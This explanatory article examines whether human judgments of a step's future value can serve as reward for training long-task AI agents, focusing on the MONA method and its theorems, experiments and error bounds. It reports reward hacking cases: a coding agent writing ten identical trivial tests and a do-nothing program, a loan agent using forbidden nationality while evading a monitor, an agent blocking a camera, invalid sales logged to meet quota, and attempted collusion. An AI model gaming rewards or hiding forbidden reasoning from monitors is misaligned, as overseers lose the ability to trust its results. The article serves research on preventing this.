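# Are Human Judgments of a Step's Long-Run Value Reliable Enough to Use as Reward?

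## What does it mean to reward a step for its expected future value?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program (the agent) acts, its surroundings respond, and a number (the reward) measures how well things went. Training then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more common. Developers use it to train language models that browse the web, write software and do research over dozens of steps. A step here is one action, after which the agent gets a reward or a response from its surroundings.

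On a long task, developers can wait until the end and reward the result, or they can ask a person to predict how useful each step will be, before any results are in, and reward the step based on that prediction. The second kind of reward is only as accurate as the person's predictions.

### A research agent with three steps

Suppose an agent receives a question in nutrition science, drafts a study plan, runs the study and writes a report. A year later, another laboratory repeats the study. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the finding holds up and 0 if it doesn't, with no reward before then. This is an outcome reward, one that depends only on the final result.

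*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) gives the standard definitions. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end, usually with a discount that shrinks distant rewards. We leave out the discount here. Our agent gets only one reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its expected return is its chance of success.

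Suppose the agent drafts one of two plans: a small study with 40 participants, which it picks three times in four, or a large one with 400. Small studies end in a confirmed finding 20% of the time and large ones 60%. Then:

- The value of the starting situation, V(s), is the expected return given how the agent usually acts: 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30.
- The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and carries on as usual afterwards. It is 0.20 for the small plan and 0.60 for the large one.
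- The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the agent's average action in the same situation. It is −0.10 for the small plan and +0.30 for the large one.

Many training methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

These numbers depend on the agent as well as the world. Suppose this agent recruits participants so badly for large studies that only 10% of them hold up. The large plan is then the worse choice, even though textbooks on study design would still recommend it. Anyone scoring the plan for its future value therefore has to predict how this particular agent will carry it out.

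### Which step earned the result?

In practice, developers don't know these probabilities. They see finished runs, each with a single result, and must work out which steps deserve credit. Pignatelli and colleagues trace this credit assignment problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who described it in 1961.

The crudest solution gives every step the same credit. Suppose the agent drafts the large plan, many participants drop out, the report is slightly muddled, and the replication fails. The return is 0, which is 0.30 below the starting value, so every step gets −0.30, including the good plan. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that this scales badly. Agents now take from 10 to more than 100 turns, and one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

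Over many runs the mistakes average out, but slowly. With success rates of 20% and 60%, the expected difference after ten runs of each plan is about two standard errors, roughly enough to tell the plans apart. If a step raises the chance of success only from 30% to 32%, the same confidence takes about 4,300 runs of each kind, which is feasible when a program can check each answer in a second but not when each result takes a year to arrive.

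*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a single final reward as becoming sparser and noisier per step as the task lengthens. Finer-grained credit does not necessarily help, because the return that follows a step also reflects later actions and luck. To address this, *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces a step's individual credit where later randomness accounts for most of the variation in returns.

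### Two ways to estimate what a step is worth

One answer is a learned value model. Developers collect finished runs and fit a model that looks at a partial run and predicts how it will end. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) presents a recent version, SCALE, which predicts eventual success from each partial run and gives that prediction less influence on the step's credit where it seems unreliable. The change in the prediction across a step serves as an estimate of the step's advantage. For the failed run above, an accurate value model might give these figures:

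| Stage of the run | Predicted chance of success | Change | Credit from the outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 0.30 | | |
| Large plan drafted | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Study run, many dropouts | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Report written, slightly muddled | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Replication fails | 0.00 | −0.40 | |

The plan now gets the credit it deserves. The changes add up to −0.30, the result minus the starting value, and the largest of them belongs to no step at all: it is the bad luck of the replication. (Some of the −0.15 may be luck too, if the dropouts had nothing to do with how the agent ran the study.)

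The model has to learn these figures from the same scarce results, and it can learn the wrong lesson from them. For example, if the agent proposes large studies mainly when the budget is generous, and the records omit the budget, the model will attribute the effect of the money to the plan. Zhang proves that in an extreme case, records of text, actions and results fit two worlds equally well, one where an action helps and one where it hurts. The solution is to return to the same starting point, try each action, and compare the results. This is often possible in software, but not in a study on people.

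The other answer is foresight approval, in which an approver, here a nutrition scientist, reads the draft plan before anyone recruits a participant and scores how useful it is likely to be. An ideal approver would give the large plan 0.60 and the small one 0.20, or +0.30 and −0.10. Training on either pair teaches the same preference because the gap is 0.40 in both. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) build a training method on such scores and insist that the approver should not see the action's outcome.

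Farquhar and colleagues name Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal of approval-directed agents as a forerunner. Instead of pursuing a goal in the world, such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking it over at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano acknowledged that the agent acts only on what looks good to both itself and the overseer, so the weaker judge of the two limits its decisions.

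Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a group building AI tools for reasoning, later made a broader call to supervise process instead of outcomes. Its example is an AI business adviser. Developers could train the adviser on business returns, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help with the evaluation. Ought argued for the second approach because it works where results come too late or never, as in policy or forecasts over decades, and because it leaves no outcome measure for the system to game. But Ought also conceded that training the whole system on a single metric will almost always do better on that metric, and that vision and language researchers abandoned more structured systems for such methods.

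Process supervision is broader than foresight approval. It can involve judging only whether a step is sound, and a sound step may not contribute to a good outcome. Foresight approval requires judging whether the step will help later, which is harder to know. *The Horizon Gap* describes nearly all the work it covers on scoring individual steps as trying to do so without human labels.

### Reward hacking

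Ought's worry about gaming is commonly called reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. The nutrition agent might learn that it can most reliably pass a replication by studying questions whose answers everyone already knows. It would then receive a reward of 1 every time while contributing nothing.

The problem arises because the reward is a stand-in for the intended goal. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives the everyday examples of user ratings standing in for helpful conversation and passing tests for working code. Rogero also cites the software company Cursor, which audited 731 coding runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from looking up a known fix. Reinforcement learning seems to encourage this kind of behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning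 Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the rate of specification gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. In one of their tests, a sales assistant short of its quota could reach it by logging invalid sales.

Approval is also a proxy. An agent that can't get reward by rigging a replication can still get it by writing a plan that only sounds good. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes the agent's incentive to set up rewards at later steps, but the agent still has an incentive to influence the approver's verdict on the current step.

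### What "reliable enough" has to cover

The word "reliable" hides several questions, and a judge can pass on one and fail on another.

Researchers call judgments reliable when different judges, or the same judge at different times, give similar scores to the same plan. If one scientist gives a plan 0.7 and a colleague gives it 0.3, the agent's reward depends partly on who scored it. If a scientist would score the plan differently next week, the reward also depends partly on when it was scored. Reliability alone doesn't make the scores accurate, since two scientists who learned the same mistaken rule will agree perfectly.

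Validity is how well the judgments predict actual results, and researchers usually report it as a correlation, r. To calculate it, they collect a few hundred scored plans, wait for the results, and divide the covariance of scores and results by the product of their standard deviations. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship to the results. If scores and results both follow bell curves, a judge with r = 0.3 picks the better of two random plans about 60% of the time, and a judge with r = 0.5 about 67%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

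Luck limits how strongly an approver's estimates can correlate with single results. In the nutrition example, an approver who knew the exact chances of success, 0.20 for small plans and 0.60 for large ones, would still reach a correlation of only about 0.38 with the eventual successes and failures. A modest correlation may therefore be due more to unpredictable results than to poor judgment.

Approvers' judgments may become less accurate once a system trains on them. For example, good plans might tend to include a frank section on the study's limitations, because careful researchers write one. An approver who rewards that section will do well on ordinary plans. But an agent in training soon learns to put one in every plan, and the section no longer helps the approver tell good plans from bad ones. A correlation measured before training therefore can't show that the judgments will stay accurate.

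### Predicting cases and rating actions

Since the 1950s, psychology researchers have studied how accurate experts' judgments are and how much experts agree. They ask experts to predict results from the facts of a case, then compare the predictions with what happened and with the predictions of simple formulas. The approver is in much the same position as these experts, having to judge from the facts without knowing the result.

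The match is imperfect because most of those studies concern cases, such as whether a patient will relapse or a student will finish a degree, while approval concerns actions. Predicting how a case will turn out is close to estimating V(s), but training needs A(s,a), which compares the actions open to the agent in the same situation. Zhang similarly distinguishes how well an action predicts success from how much it contributes causally to that success.

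A judge's estimates can correlate closely with the true chances of success and still be useless as a reward for choosing between plans. Suppose half of all research questions are easy and half are hard, with success rates around 80% and 20%, and the choice of plan moves the rate up or down by only 5 points. A judge who can spot an easy question but knows nothing about plans would still reach a correlation of 0.99.

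The mismatch can also help the approver. A scientist may have no idea whether a finding will hold up and still see that a study with 400 participants is better than one with 40, because most of the uncertainty affects both plans in the same way. A poor record at forecasting how cases will turn out is therefore a reason to doubt human approval, but it doesn't settle whether people can tell which of two actions is better.

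## How does training on human foresight work?

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is the most developed method for training on foresight approval. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it counts only the reward for the current step, so only the approver's score can account for later results.

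### From ordinary training to MONA

Suppose the nutrition agent has drafted its large study. It now has to write the criteria the second laboratory will use a year later to decide whether the finding held up. Strict criteria keep the study's chance of success at 60%. Vague criteria, which almost any result would satisfy, raise it to 95%. The developers want strict criteria, but the reward is still 1 for a confirmed finding and 0 otherwise.

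Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a that maximises r(s,a) + E[V(s′)], the reward for the current step plus the expected value of the situation s′ that follows. Writing criteria brings no immediate reward, so the choice depends on the second term, which is higher for the vague criteria (0.95 versus 0.60). If the agent sometimes writes vague criteria, training will make them more common because success tends to follow, even if the agent doesn't understand why.

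MONA drops the second term. An agent that maximised only r(s,a) would have no reason to prefer vague criteria, since both kinds earn 0 immediately, but it would also have no reason to plan well. MONA therefore adds an approval term, so the agent maximises rᴵ(s,a) + rᴬ(s,a), where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approver's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

| What the agent maximises | Strict criteria | Vague criteria |
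|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: reward now + expected later reward | 0 + 0.60 | 0 + 0.95 |
| Short-sighted training: reward now | 0 | 0 |
| MONA: reward now + approval | 0 + 0.60 | 0 + 0.60 or less |

The bottom row assumes that the scientist doesn't think the vague criteria are an improvement. The scientist doesn't have to recognise them as a trick, which is the method's main attraction, because the usual remedy for reward hacking is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward, and that fails when nobody notices.

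The change to the training code is small. Developers collect complete runs as usual, cut each run into one-step episodes, add the approval scores to the rewards and apply the same update rule. The agent still sees the history of the task, and it can carry out a plan of many steps if the approver scores each one highly.

### The incentive theorem and hacks within one step

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from a decision to the things it affects and on to the rewards counted in training. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling it. This is true exactly when the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision, through that thing, to one of the counted rewards.

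In ordinary training, every later reward counts toward today's action, so the agent has an incentive to control later situations and rewards. MONA counts only today's immediate reward and today's approval, so it gives the agent no incentive to control what happens later.

The agent's action can still affect its reward through today's approval, so the agent still has an incentive to influence the approver. Farquhar and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that achieve nothing on their own, such as blocking a sensor and then exploiting the blockage. A single-step hack is one undesired action that scores well immediately, such as a chatbot's flattering reply. MONA removes the incentive only for multi-step hacks.

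They argue in defence that people can check one action more easily than a long chain of them, and that developers can choose how much a step contains. They recommend using the largest step that the approver can evaluate accurately, and combining MONA with methods that strengthen the approver. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes one family of these methods, called amplified oversight. It aims for a judgment as good as the one a person would reach if they understood all the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect without limit. To do this, it breaks a question that is too hard to judge into questions that people can judge.

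But smaller steps are harder to compare. A whole study plan may change the chance of success by 40 percentage points, while one sentence of the plan may change it by a fraction of a point, so the approver has to distinguish between nearly equal options. Asking the agent to explain its step before the approver scores it may help, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can also make single-step hacking more likely.

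### Can the agent become better than its approver?

Two further theorems concern performance. In the first, the MONA agent behaves optimally if the approval equals the value of the next situation under the best possible behaviour, which requires a perfect approver. In the second, an expert scores each of the agent's steps by correctly judging how well things would go if the expert took over afterwards. An agent trained on those scores does at least as well as the expert from every situation.

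Suppose a scientist picks the small study three times in four, out of habit, and so succeeds 30% of the time. Shown both plans, the scientist correctly rates the large one at 0.60 and the small one at 0.20. The agent learns to pick the large plan every time and succeeds 60% of the time, if it carries out the study as well as the scientist would. Copying the scientist would have given only 30%, because the scientist's habits are worse than the scientist's judgment in this case. The guarantee depends on correct scores, and the theorem doesn't cover an approver whose scores are good but imperfect.

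The obvious objection to MONA is that ordinary training will almost always earn more of the measured reward, because it optimizes that reward directly and can discover strategies that no approver would have recommended. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have had difficulty producing Move 37, the move by the program AlphaGo that confounded Go experts in 2016. They reply that the rules of Go define winning perfectly. When the reward is only a rough stand-in for the goal, people can't always tell whether a strategy that nobody understands is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward, and developers who use MONA give up both kinds.

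### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the two with language models, both agents received the same rewards at every step, and the only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

The first setting was programming. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then wrote a program to solve it. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The program earned reward according to the share of those tests it passed. (The prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems so well that training would have had little to improve.)

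After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting the gap. On a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests not used in training, so it lost performance only on the flawed measure.

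In the second setting, the agent judged invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any reference to it, and then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. An agent that did not use nationality could therefore be right at most about 70% of the time.

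The ordinary agent exceeded the 70% limit while almost never triggering the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance dropped sharply, which shows that it was using the forbidden information. The MONA agent came close to the limit, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver one box. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera and then deliver both. To produce the approval scores, Farquhar and colleagues computed the value of every situation for an agent that behaves as intended. With those scores, the one-step agent delivered a single box. Agents that took more of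 the future rewards into account learned to block the camera.

The researchers also used the grid to test whether MONA prevents the hack only by keeping the agent from discovering it. They started with an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and MONA trained the habit away in about as many training steps as it needed to teach the task from scratch.

These results are good evidence for the incentive theorem but little evidence about human foresight, because no person scored a step in any of the experiments. Language models scored the steps in the first two settings, and checking whether a test is correct takes little foresight anyway. In the third, the approval came from an exact calculation. The researchers had also designed the settings to bring out multi-step hacks. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion in another setting, an auction between two agents, but the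 agents tried colluding and then went back to normal bidding. There was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent, so the researchers reported the result as inconclusive.

### What happens when the approval is inaccurate?

Camera Dropbox tests the effect of bad judgment more directly, because the researchers could add a known amount of random, normally distributed error to the exact scores. In some runs, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, nearly as much as the reward for delivering a box. The larger the errors, the less consistently the one-step agent did what the designers wanted.

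A longer horizon helped. With a horizon of M steps, the agent counts the real rewards of the next M steps and relies on approval only for what comes after. This is pure MONA when M is one and ordinary training when M is the length of the task. Even with large errors in the foresight, Farquhar and colleagues found horizons that gave strong performance without any hacking, and they conclude that inaccurate foresight can still work.

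A longer horizon works by bringing real rewards back in, but this also brings back the incentive to hack. Developers therefore need a horizon that is long enough for the task but too short for the hack. In a variant of the grid where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the horizon could be longer when the hack was harder. On a real task, however, nobody knows how many steps the easiest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative guess.

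They also tried removing the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval.

Random errors are also a mild test, because they follow no pattern across similar situations, whereas a scientist who overrates well-written plans will overrate them every time.

### Why not check what happens next?

If foresight is unreliable, developers could replace it with a rollout. They would let the task continue from the step to its end and use the result as the approval score. To stop the agent from cooperating with its later self, a frozen copy that no longer learns could complete the run. The idea is related to decoupled approval, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues developed in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) for agents that can influence their own feedback. Their method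 separates the collection of feedback from the agent's behaviour, and they showed that this gives the agent the right incentives for a natural class of ways feedback can be corrupted.

When Farquhar and colleagues tried rollouts with a frozen copy of the agent in the loan setting, the hacking returned. The agent learned to influence the copy, whose decisions again depended on nationality, even though training still optimized only one step at a time.

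A separate analysis helps explain why freezing the copy wasn't enough. The researchers took rewritten applications from the ordinary agent at different stages of training and had a frozen model decide them. Early in training, the frozen model earned nearly as much as the agent, so the hack did not depend on the agent's own later decisions. The agent developed a version that relied on those decisions only later in training.

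A learned value model fitted to the agent's results also learns which unnoticed tricks lead to high reward, and it will score the first step of such a trick highly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out several existing methods that generate step scores automatically from outcomes. In MONA, they deliberately use an approver who doesn't know the result, which they consider safer even though it makes accurate scoring harder.

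### Six ways to construct approval

There are options between pure prediction and pure outcome. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing the approval score, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The nutrition example, with its vague success criteria, shows how they differ.

1. The approver imagines finishing the task personally and approves steps that would help. A scientist who would run an honest study has no use for vague criteria. This is among the safest options and the most restrictive, because the agent gets no credit for a good plan that the scientist couldn't complete.

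2. The approver predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does. The agent can now get credit for plans that the scientist could evaluate but couldn't devise or carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used approval of this kind.

3. The approver delegates the prediction to someone better at it, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on results. Traders who bet on whether the finding will be confirmed would notice that vague criteria make confirmation almost certain, and the price would rise. The approver would see a high price and reward the trick without knowing why.

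4. The approver completes the task in an accurate simulator, or in reality, and uses the reward that results. This excludes hacks that the approver would almost never carry out, but the agent can nudge the approver into completing one unknowingly. The frozen copy in the loan setting demonstrated this problem.

5. The agent itself completes the task in a simulator, and the approver scores the consequences. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives resemble those of ordinary training. If it isn't, the agent at least has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.

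6. The approver lets the agent finish in the real world, observes the final reward and repeats the calculation that ordinary training would have done. This is ordinary training under another name and has no safety benefit.

The traders in the prediction market would forecast the reward better than the scientist, so using their forecasts as reward would bring the hack back. A good approver has to predict whether a step serves the developers' actual goal, which may differ from the reward they measure. A study that scores experts on how well they predict a flawed measure could therefore favour the wrong approver.

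### A later test with a learned approver

Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to compare these options by experiment, and Heath (2026) began to do so in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath confirmed the original contrast using the MONA team's released data. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the agent with exact approval never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

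Heath then replaced the exact scores with a learned approver, made of two simple classifiers trained on examples of play. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, the other the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the difference between the two served as approval. The best version also produced no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. In nearly all the remaining cases it must have failed at the task.

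The gap between 11.9% and 99.9% is hard to interpret because it reflects both a weaker approver and much less training. The agent with the best learned approver trained for 1,536 steps, and none of Heath's pilot runs exceeded 3,072, whereas the original runs took about a million. The absence of hacking is also inconclusive, as Heath points out, because an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most configurations ran only once, so luck may have influenced the figures.

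The learned approver also had an advantage that real approvers may lack, because it was trained on correctly labelled examples of hacks. Those labels are easy to supply on a 4 × 4 grid, where anyone can see that a box is blocking the camera. But MONA is meant to help where people can't recognise the hack, so nobody could supply the labels in those cases.

### Is short-sighted training worth the trouble?

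Farquhar and colleagues cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training in 2020, before MONA existed. Ngo's practical complaint was that it demands too much of the approver, who has to know in advance why each step will help, while someone who rewards results only has to recognise a good one. For example, it's easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, and a business idea after someone has tried it.

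One reply is that somebody has to predict the results anyway when they take decades, and it is safer to leave that to people than to the agent. This is convincing for the nutrition study but much less so for software, where results often arrive within minutes. Another reply is that the approver can be a person with AI assistants, who together know more than the agent in training, but this depends on amplified oversight working.

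Ngo also argued that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted agents. Take any approval function M(s,a). If the agent can't interfere with the training process, an ordinary reward exists that makes exactly the same actions optimal:

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation. Suppose γ is 1, and the large study plan and the best action after it both have an approval of 0.60. The equivalent reward for drafting the plan is then 0, and the credit arrives later, as with an outcome reward. Working out how the study will go helps an agent get a high score for its plan, whichever way developers train it. So myopic training can still produce an agent that thinks far ahead.

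Defenders of myopic training generally accept this, but they argue that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in ordinary reward. A small error in an ordinary reward can reinforce a long and drastic strategy, as when vague criteria turn out to be worth 0.35. An error in approval usually reinforces only one bad step, because the next step has to win approval again. This is plausible but far from certain, because an approver who makes the same mistake at every step could approve an entire harmful plan.

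Ngo argues that an approver who sees far enough ahead to be useful can also be manipulated by what they foresee. Imagine an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the approver predicts the rest of the book, and the propaganda in that prediction leads them to score the paragraph more highly. An approver who can't predict the book in that much detail is safe from this. But according to Ngo, they also can't reward the early steps of any plan that depends on details, such as making particular bolts for a rocket months before anyone needs them.

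The rocket is a hard case for MONA. The choice between a small and a large nutrition study is an easier case because it doesn't depend on such details. The severity of Ngo's dilemma depends on how often good steps look good to people who see only an outline, which is an empirical question about people and tasks.

The MONA team concedes part of the criticism. MONA training removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, but an agent may still carry one out. It may have picked up goals elsewhere in its training, or stumble on the first half of a hack because that half also looks good to the approver. Farquhar and colleagues also couldn't prove that a shorter horizon always means less long-term reward. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

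### Has anyone needed it yet?

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first and to correct the reward whenever they caught a hack. This works as long as developers can notice the problem, fix it without breaking the agent, replace the agent, and do all of this before serious harm occurs. They made an exception for safety properties so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. They compared training against a weak monitor in such cases to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor misses.

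Reward hacking has since become a practical problem. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites recent reports from leading laboratories that it can emerge when they train production models. These reports weaken the case for waiting, but they don't show that MONA is needed, because it would help only with hacks that take several steps.

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have reported training a deployed model with MONA, and Heath's pilot appears to be the only independent test. However, a similar method has been widely used for years. In the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, people rate single replies, and training typically counts only that reply's rating. The raters may also use some foresight without being told to. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people often consider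 future consequences when giving feedback, and that researchers can model this feedback as an estimate of advantage.

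## How accurate must a step judgment be?

Farquhar and colleagues proved that an approver whose scores are perfect produces an optimal agent, but no scientist can score study plans perfectly. The amount of error that training can tolerate depends mostly on the kind of error and the length of the task.

### Ranking and calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that 60% of the plans scored at 0.60 succeed. An approver can be badly calibrated and still useful, because a short-sighted agent compares only the actions open to it in its current situation. In the nutrition example, the small plan succeeds 20% of the time and the large one 60%. Here is how three approvers might score them:

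| Approver | Small plan | Large plan | Largest error | Plan the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | Large |
| Optimist | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 | Large |
| Fence-sitter | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.21 | Small |

The optimist's scores are much less accurate than the fence-sitter's, but they train the better agent. An approver can add any amount to all the scores in one situation, or multiply them all by a positive number, without changing which action scores highest. The amount can differ between situations, so an approver who overrates every plan for an easy question by the same amount doesn't change which plan wins.

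This freedom has limits. If the large study also carries an immediate penalty of 0.10 for its cost, the optimist's gap of 0.05 is too small to outweigh the penalty, although the true gap of 0.40 is large enough. Small gaps also slow training methods that adjust the agent in proportion to the advantage.

In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) test an agent that moves left or right along a row of ten cells, with a rough guess at each cell's value standing in for part of the later reward. One set of guesses came from the results of a short-sighted agent, and another from the results of random moves. The random moves earned less from the starting cell, but their values followed the same trend as the optimal values. Even when the researchers halved the discount factor, which makes the agent much more short-sighted, it found the best route with the guesses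 from random moves, but not with the other set.

In ordinary training, the agent learns to maximise the sum of step rewards over the whole task. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), this leads to the best outcomes if and only if the total step reward that follows from each action ranks the actions correctly. Ranking them correctly by their individual step scores is not enough.

### How errors add up over a long task

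A classical result limits the damage that inaccurate scores can do. Suppose every score is within ε of the best attainable action value, which is the expected return if the agent takes the action now and acts optimally afterwards. Singh and Yee give a short proof in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994), slightly improving on an earlier result by Bertsekas. The reasoning goes like this:

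1. Call the best action's true value Q. Its score is at least Q − ε.
2. The agent prefers another action only if that action's score is at least as high, so it also scores at least Q − ε.
3. The true value of that action can be at most ε below its score, so it is at least Q − 2ε. The wrong choice therefore costs at most 2ε.
4. This assumes that the agent acts optimally from then on, but it can lose another 2ε at every later step. Over H steps, the total loss is at most 2εH. With a discount γ on later rewards, it is at most 2ε + 2εγ + 2εγ² + …, which equals 2ε/(1 − γ).

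An approver who is never off by more than two percentage points (ε = 0.02) would be extraordinarily accurate for judgments about research. The table shows the guarantee for that ε and the accuracy needed to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.10.

| Steps (H) | Largest possible loss if ε = 0.02 | ε needed for a loss of at most 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
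| 50 | 2.00 | 0.001 |

A chance of success can't fall by more than 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out once a task has 25 or more steps. Dividing the same task into ten times as many steps means the approver has to be ten times as accurate for the same guarantee.

A stronger discount lowers the bound without solving the problem. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.40 however long the task is. But a success 50 steps away has a discounted value of only about 0.005, so an agent that never succeeds also satisfies the bound. Singh and Yee warn that an agent can fail completely and still have a small discounted loss.

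In the worst case, the loss does grow with task length. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) constructs a task in which nearly correct values rank the actions in the wrong order, and an agent that looks one step ahead loses an amount proportional to εγ/(1 − γ). The paper also proves that looking k steps ahead lowers the upper bound on the loss to the order of εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.98, the multiplier on ε falls from 49 for one step to about 4.5 for ten. This is consistent with the Camera Dropbox results, where a longer horizon made up for noisy approval but risked bringing back the hack.

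On most tasks, the loss should be smaller than the worst case, because the agent chooses wrongly only when two actions have similar values and the errors reverse their order. If the best action is more than 2ε better than every alternative, the agent always chooses it. For example, if the values of the two study plans differ by 0.40, errors below 0.20 are harmless. The loss is therefore at most 2ε times the number of steps where another action is within 2ε of the best, not 2ε times the total number of steps. If only five of the 50 steps are that close, an approver with ε = 0.02 causes a loss of at most 0.20.

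Errors that affect all the actions in a situation equally also cancel out, so the loss depends on how badly the approver misjudges the differences between actions. If the approver is never wrong by more than d about a difference, the loss is at most dH, however inaccurate the individual scores are.

These limits depend on the largest error across all situations, but studies of expert judgment usually report a correlation or an average error. An approver can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about the unusual plans that an agent may try during training.

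### Judging by one's own way of continuing

The best attainable value is a demanding standard because nobody knows how well a nutrition study would go if every later decision were optimal. An approver can more easily predict how the study would go if they took over after this step. MONA's second performance theorem uses such predictions as scores, and the agent can outperform the approver because it always takes the top-rated action.

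By a standard result called the performance difference lemma, the agent's return minus the approver's equals, on average, the sum of the advantages of the agent's actions over its run. Each action's advantage is measured by how things would go if the approver continued from there.

The scientist who usually picks the small study out of habit succeeds 30% of the time. Always choosing the large plan has an advantage of 0.30, so the agent succeeds 60% of the time. If each of the three scores can be wrong by up to 0.02, the errors reduce the agent's gain by at most 0.12, and it still succeeds at least 48% of the time. An agent can therefore outperform an imperfect approver as long as its better choices add more to its success rate than scoring errors take away.

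An agent rewarded according to a person's judgment of each step may miss strategies that the person couldn't finish. Suppose a scientist is judging an agent's choice between two methods of analysis. The familiar method succeeds 60% of the time, and the new one always succeeds if the last step is done correctly. The agent can do that step, but the scientist would manage it only one time in five. The scientist scores the first step of the new method at 0.20, which is correct for the scientist's own chance of success, and the agent learns the familiar method instead.

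Great skill can also make an approver's scores less useful. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) studied step rewards for language models that solve mathematics problems. They had a second model continue from each step to estimate the chance of success. A very strong second model can succeed from almost any step, so its chance of success hardly changes after a useless one, such as restating the question. A very weak one fails whatever the step. They recommend a second model that succeeds after good steps and fails after bad ones, and found that it can be weaker than the model being trained. Similarly, a brilliant scientist who could make either study plan work would have little reason to score them differently, even if the agent could succeed with only one of them.

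### A biased person or a noisy rollout?

Developers could avoid human judgment by averaging the results of several rollouts from the same step. Each result is an unbiased estimate of how well the agent does from there, but a single success or failure is very noisy. A person's score may be much less noisy but biased.

An approver's judgments can be compared with rollouts by their average squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. An approver with a fixed bias b has a squared error of b². If single rollouts have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent rollouts has a squared error of s²/n. The approver is more accurate when n is below s²/b².

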